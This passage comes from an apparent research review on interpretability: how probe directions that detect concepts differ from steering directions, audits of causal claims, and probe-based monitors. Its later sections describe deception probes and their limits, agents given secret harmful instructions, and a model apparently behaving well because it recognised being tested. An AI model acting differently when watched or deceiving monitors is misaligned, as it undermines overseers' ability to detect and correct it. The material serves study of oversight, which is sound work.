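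The vector clearly controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. The margin included the model's confidence in abstaining, the fifth option, which averaged 0.12 in one group of questions and 0.27 in the other, so the vector may partly encode a preference for abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But the model always picks the most probable option, so measuring that shift is close to measuring abstention itself, and it can't distinguish higher confidence from a greater willingness to answer.

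### Why a good detector can be a poor edit

A small example shows how detecting and steering can require different directions. Let an activation have two coordinates. When a concept is present, the first coordinate is higher by 1 on average and the second is unchanged, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0). With the concept held fixed, each coordinate follows a bell curve with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In matrix form, the covariance within each class is

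Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

The best detector for such data is a weighted sum of the coordinates with weights

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but it shares most of the first coordinate's noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate therefore leaves the gap between the classes at 1 and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19. For bell curves of equal width,

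AUROC = Φ(gap / √(2 × variance))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The AUROC is 0.76 along the mean difference and 0.95 along the detector, which points 42° away from it.

Now let the output be a weighted sum of the two coordinates. Adding a vector changes the output by the same amount on every prompt, and that amount depends on the output's weights:

| What the output equals | Effect of adding the mean difference (length 1) | Effect of adding the detector (scaled to length 1) |
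|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | +1 | +0.74 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | −0.67 |
| First coordinate − 0.9 × second | +1 | +1.35 |

The recorded activations are identical in all three cases, so they can't show which edit is better. If the output depends only on the first coordinate, adding the detector has 74% of the effect of adding the mean difference. If the output depends only on the second, adding the detector lowers it, though one might expect adding the concept to raise it. The detector is the better steering direction only in the third case, where the network happens to combine the coordinates the same way the probe does.

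Adding the mean difference to activations without the concept makes their average equal to the average with the concept. If the output is linear in the activation, the average output then changes by exactly the gap a researcher would observe between the two classes without an edit. This advantage is lost if later layers respond nonlinearly, or if the concept also affects the output through other token positions. The mean difference also includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, such as length.

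The two directions are related by the covariance matrix. Multiplying the detector's weights by Σ gives

Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0)

which points along the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues described the general relation for brain imaging in 2014. The covariance matrix of the data, multiplied by a linear decoder's weights, gives the pattern of activity that varies with the decoder's score.

### Park and colleagues' condition

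The angle between a detector and a steering direction also depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose someone multiplies the second coordinate in the example by 10 and adjusts the later layers to compensate. The detector's weights become (1, −0.09) and the mean difference stays (1, 0), so the angle shrinks from 42° to 5°. The detector's scores and the network's outputs stay the same. But using the detector's weights as a steering vector is now a different edit, because the rescaling multiplies displacements along the second coordinate by 10 and divides the detector's weight on it by 10.

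Park and colleagues asked when one vector can both detect a concept and steer it. Their answer, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates, is to change coordinates using an invertible matrix A. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation λ and a vector for that token. Replacing λ with A⁻ᵀλ and multiplying the token vectors by A leaves all the scores unchanged. Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts that can vary independently have vectors at right angles. In the new coordinates, one vector v can both detect a concept and steer it.

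In the original coordinates, the corresponding directions are

- reading: w = A⁻¹v
- steering: s = Aᵀv = AᵀA w

The probe's weights w and the steering direction AᵀAw point the same way only if multiplying w by AᵀA changes its length but not its direction. A researcher who adds w itself to an activation is assuming that the two directions match.

Park and colleagues also require that steering along v leave the probabilities of other concepts unchanged. For example, raising the chance of a female word should not change whether the model answers in English or French. Both conditions apply to the final activation, just before the model scores the tokens. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where the effect also depends on how the remaining layers transform the edit.

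### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two extremes in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, more than there are training examples, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. They therefore added a multiple of the identity matrix I:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

Here λ is a number, whereas Park and colleagues use the symbol for an activation. A large λ gives the mean difference, while a small one corrects strongly for correlated noise. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives a direction 24° from the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.87. To make λ comparable across models, they expressed it in units of τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class.

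They tested truthfulness on questions with true and false answers, measuring how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. They tested sentiment on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, measuring the shift from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

A longer steering vector may look better only because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in next-token probabilities (the KL divergence) on 200 unrelated sentences. This is fairer than giving every vector the same length, although two edits with equal effects on unrelated sentences could still disrupt the task by different amounts.

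In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. The last two columns of the table give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering effect, original texts | Steering effect, matched texts |
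|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness with the original texts, steering with the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference in all three models (99% to 111% of its effect). This detector was at 3τ in Llama and Qwen. Some directions between the best detector and the mean difference steered even better.

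Much of the good result for sentiment came from a mismatch between the texts. The probe read the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only 24 words of a review and the phrase about the experience. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the one at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. Gemma reached 130% for truthfulness because matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt. Without that instruction, the mean difference lost about two-thirds of its effect, so the 130% is relative to a much weaker direction.

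They then repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were. Their rule allowed the two groups of near-best directions to overlap partly, but in 55 combinations the groups didn't overlap at all. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't improve truthfulness. Steering was also weak at some layers that fitted the pattern. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they aren't 60 independent confirmations.

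A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects behaviour, then

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (length of push along w / length of push along Δμ) × cos(angle)

At λ = τ, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. This formula correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. It underestimated how well the intermediate directions would steer sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some component at right angles to the mean difference must also have affected sentiment in those two models.

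Detectors also transferred between models better than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using text unrelated to the two concepts. They applied the forward map to steering vectors, which are displacements, and the transpose of the reverse map to probes, which are weights. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. The two percentages measure different things. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the unrelated text, so some of the loss may be due to the maps.

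The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model could reach the right answer to a factual question. Steering towards "unknown" along the mean difference turned an extra 18% to 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of confident errors. Steering along the best detector's direction worked about as well in Qwen and Gemma, and somewhat worse in Llama.

A detector can also help by selecting which prompts to steer. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to flag questions and steered only those, along the mean difference. They compared this with steering every question more weakly, at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. Selective steering increased abstentions on uncertain errors more in all three models. In Qwen, the increase was 25 percentage points, compared with 12 from steering every question. This method works if the probe's predictions are accurate,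 even when adding the probe's own direction would have little effect. Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about the first answer token worked about as well, so this use didn't necessarily require reading the activations.

### Invented places and the angle between directions

The gap between detection and steering was wider for the invented places and works in Galeone and colleagues' study. Probes had a perfect AUROC, but adding the mean difference increased fabrication. A likely reason is that the mean difference separated invented entities from real ones, and the model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. The two groups of prompts therefore didn't correspond to refusing and answering, as they did in the refusal study.

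They also built a steering direction from the model's output vocabulary. Each token's output vector is the direction that most directly raises that token's score, so they took the average vector for words that often open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". They built a detector in the same way from cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", and confident ones, such as "Paris". The steering direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the detector (an angle of about 83°) and −0.06 with the mean difference. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

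Adding the vocabulary-based detector reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, so the title *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* is too strong for that detector. Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detector by 15° towards the steering direction and tried it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as a fictional treaty. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities. It's unclear how much the rotation mattered. In a preliminary test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 80% to 90% of the time at every angle from 0° to 90°, compared with 60% without steering.

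Galeone and colleagues found that a small cosine between the detector and the steering direction does not predict that a behaviour will be hard to steer. Their code-formatting direction steered perfectly, but its cosine was 1 only because the same vector also served as the detector. A separate detector computed from the activations was nearly at right angles to the formatting direction, as in the case of invented entities, so the cosine was close to chance whether or not steering worked.

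Many directions can detect the same concept. The vocabulary-based detector and the mean difference both separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, yet the cosine similarity between them was only 0.11. If a network copies a concept into two coordinates, either coordinate alone is a perfect detector, and the two are at right angles. Later layers may use only one of them. A steering direction's angle to one detector is therefore weak evidence about its angle to the others.

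Results from other models are another reason not to use the cosine as a predictor. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models that Galeone and colleagues compared, but a small Llama model refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma fabricated most of its answers. The cosine also depends on the word lists, so different lists could have given a different value without any change in how the model behaves. "I" counts as both a cautious opening and a refusal, "The" is on the opposing list both times, and "It" is grouped with "I" in one case and with "The" in the other.

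They propose testing instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The formatting direction did, with an AUROC of about 1, but the refusal direction separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule. The test also requires a direction already shown to steer, so it can't replace the steering experiment.

### Steering with probes during training

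Most comparisons of reading and steering use finished models, but *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared the two during training. The study covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. At each point, Xun trained probes for four families of tasks, then added each probe's direction at one place in the network and measured how much the right answer's score changed relative to its closest rival's. Adding random directions of the same length provided a baseline.

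The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, Xun could not distinguish the effect of steering from that of a random push, because it was within two standard deviations of the average random effect. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made it less likely. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 combinations would fall outside this range by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of a real effect, although the four negative ones cluster early in training.

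Xun chose a simple edit, pushing along the direction the probe reads. If a readable direction is also a useful control, this push should have some effect. It had none, and neither did stronger pushes along the same direction, so the original edit was probably not just too small. The result is good evidence against the assumption that any accurate probe supplies a steering vector.

This result is much weaker evidence that the models couldn't be steered. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the mean difference would have been a better choice of direction, and an edit across several layers might have succeeded where an edit in one place failed. Comparing a probe with random directions also can't show whether the probe's direction was poor or whether no direction would have worked in that place. A direction already known to change the answer from that place would have been a useful control.

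The measurements were also less precise in larger models. The largest effect in the study was 0.016 on the scale of token scores, below the typical random effects of 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models. Steering had almost no practical effect in those two models, but the experiment couldn't have detected a small real effect.

Xun also reports that the concept's strength along the probe's direction grew during training, 57-fold in the largest model, while the ratio of steering's effect to this strength stayed below 0.11%. Dividing a tiny effect by a number that grows so much gives a tiny ratio even if the effect doesn't change. The ratio therefore isn't separate evidence that the direction has less and less effect on later layers.

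The probes may have scored near-perfectly at step 1,000 by detecting particular words or templates, since the tasks are controlled contrasts between prompt formats. That step is less than 1% of the way through training, when the three largest models' own outputs separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.57. Heap and colleagues found that even networks with random weights can preserve information about words and templates. If that is what the early probes detected, they show that the prompts differed in a readable way, but there is little reason to expect steering along that difference to improve the answers. Xun's main text doesn't report running the same probes on untrained networks, which would help to settle this.

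### Benchmarks for detection and steering

Benchmarks can score detection and steering separately on many concepts. An early example, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), has 29 grammatical tasks. For each task, *CausalGym* finds a direction that separates two kinds of sentence, such as those with the subject "author" and those with the subject "authors". It then swaps the coordinate along this direction between two sentences and measures how far the log-odds move from one continuation ("is") to the other ("are"). The table gives the range of average effects in nine Pythia models.

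| Direction | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Trained to change the output (distributed alignment search) | 3.94 to 10.74 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 1.16 to 3.72 |
| Mean difference | 1.04 to 3.22 |
| Σ⁻¹Δμ | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Random | 0.01 to 0.05 |

The detector Σ⁻¹Δμ did little better than a random direction, partly because of the type of edit. Swapping a coordinate along a direction at an angle θ to the mean difference moves the activation, on average, only cos θ times as far as swapping along the mean difference itself. Only a fraction cos θ of that movement points along the mean difference. If no other movement affects the output, the swap has cos²θ times the effect of a swap along the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the detector has 74% of the mean difference's effect when a researcher adds a vector of fixed length, but 55% in a swap. At a cosine of 0.1,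 a swap would have 1% of the effect.

The ordinary probes outperformed the mean difference in every model, which seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker's findings. But Arora and colleagues trained these probes with a heavy penalty on large weights, after finding that the penalty made them steer better. They did not establish why. Part of the reason may be that the penalty pulls a probe towards the mean difference. When a heavy penalty keeps all the weights close to zero, the probe gives every example a probability of about one half. Each example then has about equal influence on the weights, and if the two classes are the same size, the weights point along the mean difference.

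Their tuning experiments fit this explanation. In the smallest model, the probe's effect was 0.85 without a penalty, 1.18 with a moderate penalty, and 1.05 with the heaviest, which is almost the same as the mean difference's 1.04. The best probes were therefore probably between the pure detector and the mean difference, where Sadeghi and Becker also found their best steering directions for sentiment.

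Distributed alignment search had the largest effects. To see how much of this came from its training on the output, Arora and colleagues replaced the grammatical continuations with the unrelated words "dog" and "give", and subtracted the resulting effects from the original ones. In the largest model, the method's score fell from 9.95 to 2.48, below the mean difference at 2.85 and the probe at 3.79. The direction that changes the output most may therefore owe some of its effect to the search rather than to how the model normally processes grammar.

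*AxBench* (2025) extended the comparison to open-ended writing, where a steered model has to follow an instruction while including a given concept. Sadeghi and Becker cite it as evidence that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used to edit the model. The benchmark is best known for its finding that sparse autoencoders steered worse than simple baselines. Its detection scores also depend on the choice to score every token in a text and keep the highest value. When Sadeghi and Becker scored their own directions this way, the AUROC for truthfulness was 0.05 to 0.10 lower than when they read only the last token.

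Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to select and name the latents, they steered almost as well as the benchmark's reference method, LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. Even when they used only the parts of their selection method that measure how interpretable a latent is, the chosen latents were surprisingly good at producing the concepts in their labels. The original low scores may therefore have been due more to the benchmark's choice of latents than to a lack of useful steering directions in the autoencoders.

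## Audits of published claims and the dispute over stating assumptions

A direction that detects a concept may not steer it, so "a probe can predict refusal from this layer" and "this layer controls refusal" require different evidence. Researchers often test only one of these claims and describe the result in words that suggest the other. Two audits from 2026 examined how often this happens and whether papers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on.

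### Wording and evidence in 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers written between 2021 and 2026. They placed each claim on Pearl's three levels twice, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts:

gap = max(0, level of the wording − level of the method)

Probing is a level 1 method, while patching, ablation and steering are level 2. The phrase "is decodable from" counts as a level 1 claim, "causally affects" as level 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as level 3. The table leaves out one claim that had no empirical method.

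| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% | The wording matches the method |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% | A patching result described as "the circuit" |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% | A probing result described as what the model "encodes" |

Overall, 53.5% of the claims can be read as stronger than the evidence (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The share was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the result.

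The mismatch was more common for purely observational evidence. About 36 claims rested on a level 1 method, and these must include all 23 two-level gaps, so researchers described at least 64% of their observational results in level 3 language. At most 51% of claims based on interventions had any gap. Joshi and colleagues don't report these shares, but both follow from the published counts.

These figures depend heavily on how the claims' wording is interpreted. The coding rules put "encodes" at level 3, but a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. If all 23 two-level gaps come from such verbs, reading them as the checklist does would lower the total from 53.5% to 41% or less. In a milder check, Joshi and colleagues dropped the 12 gaps that rested only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb, which lowered the total to 47.0%.

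The coding rules also treat "the circuit" as a level 3 claim because it implies uniqueness, but Pearl's third level concerns what would have happened in a particular run. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues say that going from "a circuit" to "the only circuit" is not a mismatch of levels, because the missing evidence is evidence against the alternatives. The total therefore combines claims that need a different kind of experiment with claims that need evidence against rival explanations.

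A gap doesn't mean a finding is wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the total as evidence that the field's results are unreliable. One paper in the sample has a gap because it described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, yet several groups have replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues also give examples of wording that matches the method. A study of probes in a deployed system concluded that "probes fail to generalise", which describes how the tool performed and makes no claim about what the model does internally.

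### Agreement among the annotators

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the original annotations with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt, then scored the same claims. Krippendorff's α measures their agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judgement | α | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
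| Level of the wording | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Size of the gap | 0.56 | 41.4% |

Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance for the two levels, and the wording fell below it. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. With the fixed prompt, Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, about 12 percentage points lower than in the original session. The confidence interval of 44% to 63% accounts for the choice of papers but not of annotator or procedure, so the real uncertainty is wider. The models all learned from the same literature, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are right. The audit is good evidence that strong wording is common, but not that the rate is close to 53.5%.

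### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers often report a good validation score as if it also established identification. The score measures what changed when researchers intervened, but identification requires a reason why that change supports the proposed mechanism over its rivals.

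In activation patching, the validation score is how far the patch moves the model's answer. To conclude that the model normally uses the patched component in this way, a researcher needs further assumptions:

- **Completeness:** the proposed circuit includes every pathway that matters for the behaviour.
- **Exclusivity:** the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score measures the behaviour that the claim is about.

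In Makelov and colleagues' three-value network, the patch gets a perfect validation score by activating a dormant pathway, so the exclusivity assumption is false. Repeating the patch on more inputs would give the same score. Stating the assumption suggests a better test, which is to replace the component's whole activation with one from a real run, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2 Small.

Other methods have similar gaps:

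| Method | Usual validation score | Assumption that the score doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | Change in behaviour when a latent is made active | The dictionary matches the model's own features, and these don't split into simpler ones |
| Causal abstraction | Share of swaps that match the algorithm | The search found a real correspondence and didn't create one |
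| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after the ablation | The information was in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

### Ten papers and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu first selected ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder assessed the papers, including their main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five offered a validation score as causal support without separating validation from identification, and three more did so to some extent. Only the papers by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues separated the two, and both were about how validation scores can mislead.

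Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the coder recorded no test that could have refuted the assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit. But the paper's completeness check comes close to being such a test, and the circuit failed it in the worst case.

Two people worked separately on a larger sample of 30 papers, using each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Cohen's κ, like α, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

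| What the coders judged | Same answer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its identification assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it tests them | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a validation score takes their place | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Nineteen papers gave a validation score instead of stating their assumptions if every disagreement between the coders is resolved in the paper's favour, and 26 did if every disagreement is resolved against it. The lenient count includes all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Another coder later used the same records to judge whether each paper stated its assumptions and whether it gave a score instead, but agreement with the lenient results was only κ = 0.08 on the first judgement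 and 0.25 on the second.

Abstracts are suitable evidence of what people see if they read no further, including whether a causal claim appears without its assumptions. But an abstract doesn't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the count of 0 out of 30 would probably have been the same even if several papers had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they used only abstracts, but they mistakenly treat the zero as their most robust finding. The only evidence about full texts comes from the first ten papers. Lin and Liu didn't choose these at random, and even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one.

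*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader audit. The researchers used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on the model's answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the network, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22. The audit didn't cover identification assumptions, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret if the paper hasn't defined what an explanation should achieve.

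### The disclosure rule

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to say which assumptions the claim depends on. They propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim about association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
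4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

The rule doesn't commit researchers to any one theory of causation. For the indirect-object circuit, it would have required Wang and colleagues to list completeness, exclusivity and metric sufficiency as assumptions, and to test the first two. Dormant pathways would then have been an open question a year before Makelov and colleagues raised it.

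Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to watch for this. The rule also exempts papers that make no causal claim, so a researcher could easily avoid it by replacing "controls" with "is associated with" and leaving readers to draw the causal conclusion.

Other researchers want papers to disclose different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a method should show the whole equivalence class instead of one arbitrary member. For Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, this would mean reporting every circuit that fits the evidence. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* points out that someone has to define the variables before identification can begin, and asks researchers to share how they assigned their labels. The definition can matter a great deal, as it did when Kazei counted refusals by their opening words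 and then by the full reply.

### Success on tasks as the test

Some researchers think stating assumptions matters less than showing that a method works. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues recommend measuring progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is one that researchers can try on today's models, and success on it should be evidence of progress towards a real safety goal.

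They reached this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had reduced the reconstruction error, but didn't know how useful an autoencoder with a given error would be. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

The pragmatic view doesn't support inferring an edit's effect from a probe. The Google DeepMind team counts predicting an intervention's effect as a proxy task, and a researcher has to run the intervention to check the prediction. Their example is the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. If that is true, removing the direction should make a model comply with harmful requests.

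Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging findings by the decisions they make possible outside interpretability research. A paper does well by this standard if it specifies an action precisely and shows that the action helps. They want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, because a method can beat every other interpretability technique and still be worse than a well-written prompt. For edits to a model, they also want evidence that the intervention has its predicted effect, works in other settings and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. These requirements cover much of what a causal claim needs.

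### Rival explanations that pass the same task

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if the task rules out explanations that would pass it but fail at the goal. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. If every deceptive run in the benchmark contains an admission, a detector of admissions would catch 100% of the cases, and so would a detector of deception. If only one deceptive run in five contains an admission after deployment, the detector of admissions would catch only 20%. Revealing the difference beforehand would take deceptive runs without admissions, not more runs of the same kind.

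The Google DeepMind team accepts this point and advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a proxy could diverge from the goal. It cites a case in which Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model showed none, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. One explanation is that the edit revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Another is that the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it caused the behaviour. Only the first explanation implies that the unedited model would misbehave outside a test. The Google DeepMind team doubts the second but calls it an important confounder to check.

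Joshi and colleagues go too far, however, when they say that identifiability makes the failure of sparse autoencoder probes on new data predictable. The theory shows only that success wasn't guaranteed. A probe that reads the wrong feature can still work on new data if that feature remains correlated with the right one. Researchers discovered the failure by running the task.

The pragmatic side is right about claims limited to the conditions tested. If an edit reduces refusals by 40 percentage points on a representative sample of requests, a developer can expect about the same reduction on similar requests without knowing why the edit works. Task results are also the right evidence for choosing between methods, and Orgad and colleagues are right that anyone who claims a method is useful should compare it with simpler alternatives.

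Joshi and colleagues, and Lin and Liu, are right about claims that go further, such as claims that an edit will work against a new kind of jailbreak, that a model uses a certain direction to represent honesty, or that a circuit is the only one responsible for a behaviour. A task can support such a claim only if it includes cases in which the rival explanations predict different results.

Some research has no practical task that could test its claims. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argues for studying what thinking and meaning are in a neural network even when the answers have no foreseeable use. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that understanding a network's mechanisms is especially valuable when external evidence can't distinguish between hypotheses. Claims without a practical test are the most exposed to the identification problem, because no failure in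 use will reveal a mistake. Predicting the effects of new edits can partly replace a practical task, as it did for Othello-GPT.

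## Safety arguments that need only prediction

Many safety measures read a model's activations but never edit them. For example, a developer can run a probe on a deployed model and, when the score is high, block the reply or ask a person to review it. The probe has to predict bad behaviour, but this works even if changing the activations wouldn't change the behaviour.

### The monitoring argument

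The case for such a monitor has two premises:

1. In tests, the probe's score passes a threshold on most runs with bad behaviour and on few of the others.
2. Deployment resembles the tests, in that bad and good runs pass the threshold about as often as they did there.

If both are true, an alarm makes bad behaviour more likely and silence makes it less likely. Let d be the share of bad runs that set off the alarm, f the share of good runs that do, and π the share of all runs that are bad. Bayes' rule gives

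P(bad | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

P(bad | silence) = (1 − d)π / ((1 − d)π + (1 − f)(1 − π))

Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and an alarm goes off in 95% of bad runs (d) and 1% of good ones (f). Then about one alarm in 106 is real, and about one in 200,000 runs without an alarm is bad. A run with an alarm is still 94 times as likely to be bad as an average run, so an alarm is a good reason to check more closely, but not to punish a user.

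Neither formula contains do(). A monitor that read h would predict refusals equally well in the invented network whose later layers ignored h and in the one that used it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, likewise allow that a feature tracking deception could be causally important or a "side product". Xun also notes that monitoring can be viable where steering is not.

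In an extreme example, *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on the second model's activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, even though editing those activations could not have changed what Gemini did. But AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while a monitor has to use one. At a 2% false-alarm rate the probe caught 56.8% of falsification cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

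An alarm also isn't evidence that the probe has found a secret intention. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that a fixed network's input determines its activations, so the activations can't add information to a complete record of that input. A probe can still be useful because it makes the information easy to extract.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely used deception probe in 2025. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how it works. The training data pair statements of fact with instructions that encourage either honesty or deception, and a linear classifier learns to tell the two apart from activations at one layer. The probe scores a new reply by averaging over the reply's tokens.

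Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of the average scores of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, detection on a roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Newer probes do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something it knew. They tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something harmful. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The activations the probe scored came after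 the action, so they couldn't have caused it.

The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of scenarios, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that monitored only the agents' visible actions. The advantage was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe's detection rate on the later steps of the largest Qwen agent's harmful runs was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. This is strong evidence for the first premise but weaker evidence for the second, because the researchers set the thresholds on the test runs and the agents were following instructions to misbehave.

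### Unfamiliar inputs

The second premise is rarely true by default. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) states that the training data for monitoring probes are almost always synthetic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states that a statistical guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only if the harmless cases in calibration and deployment come from the same distribution.

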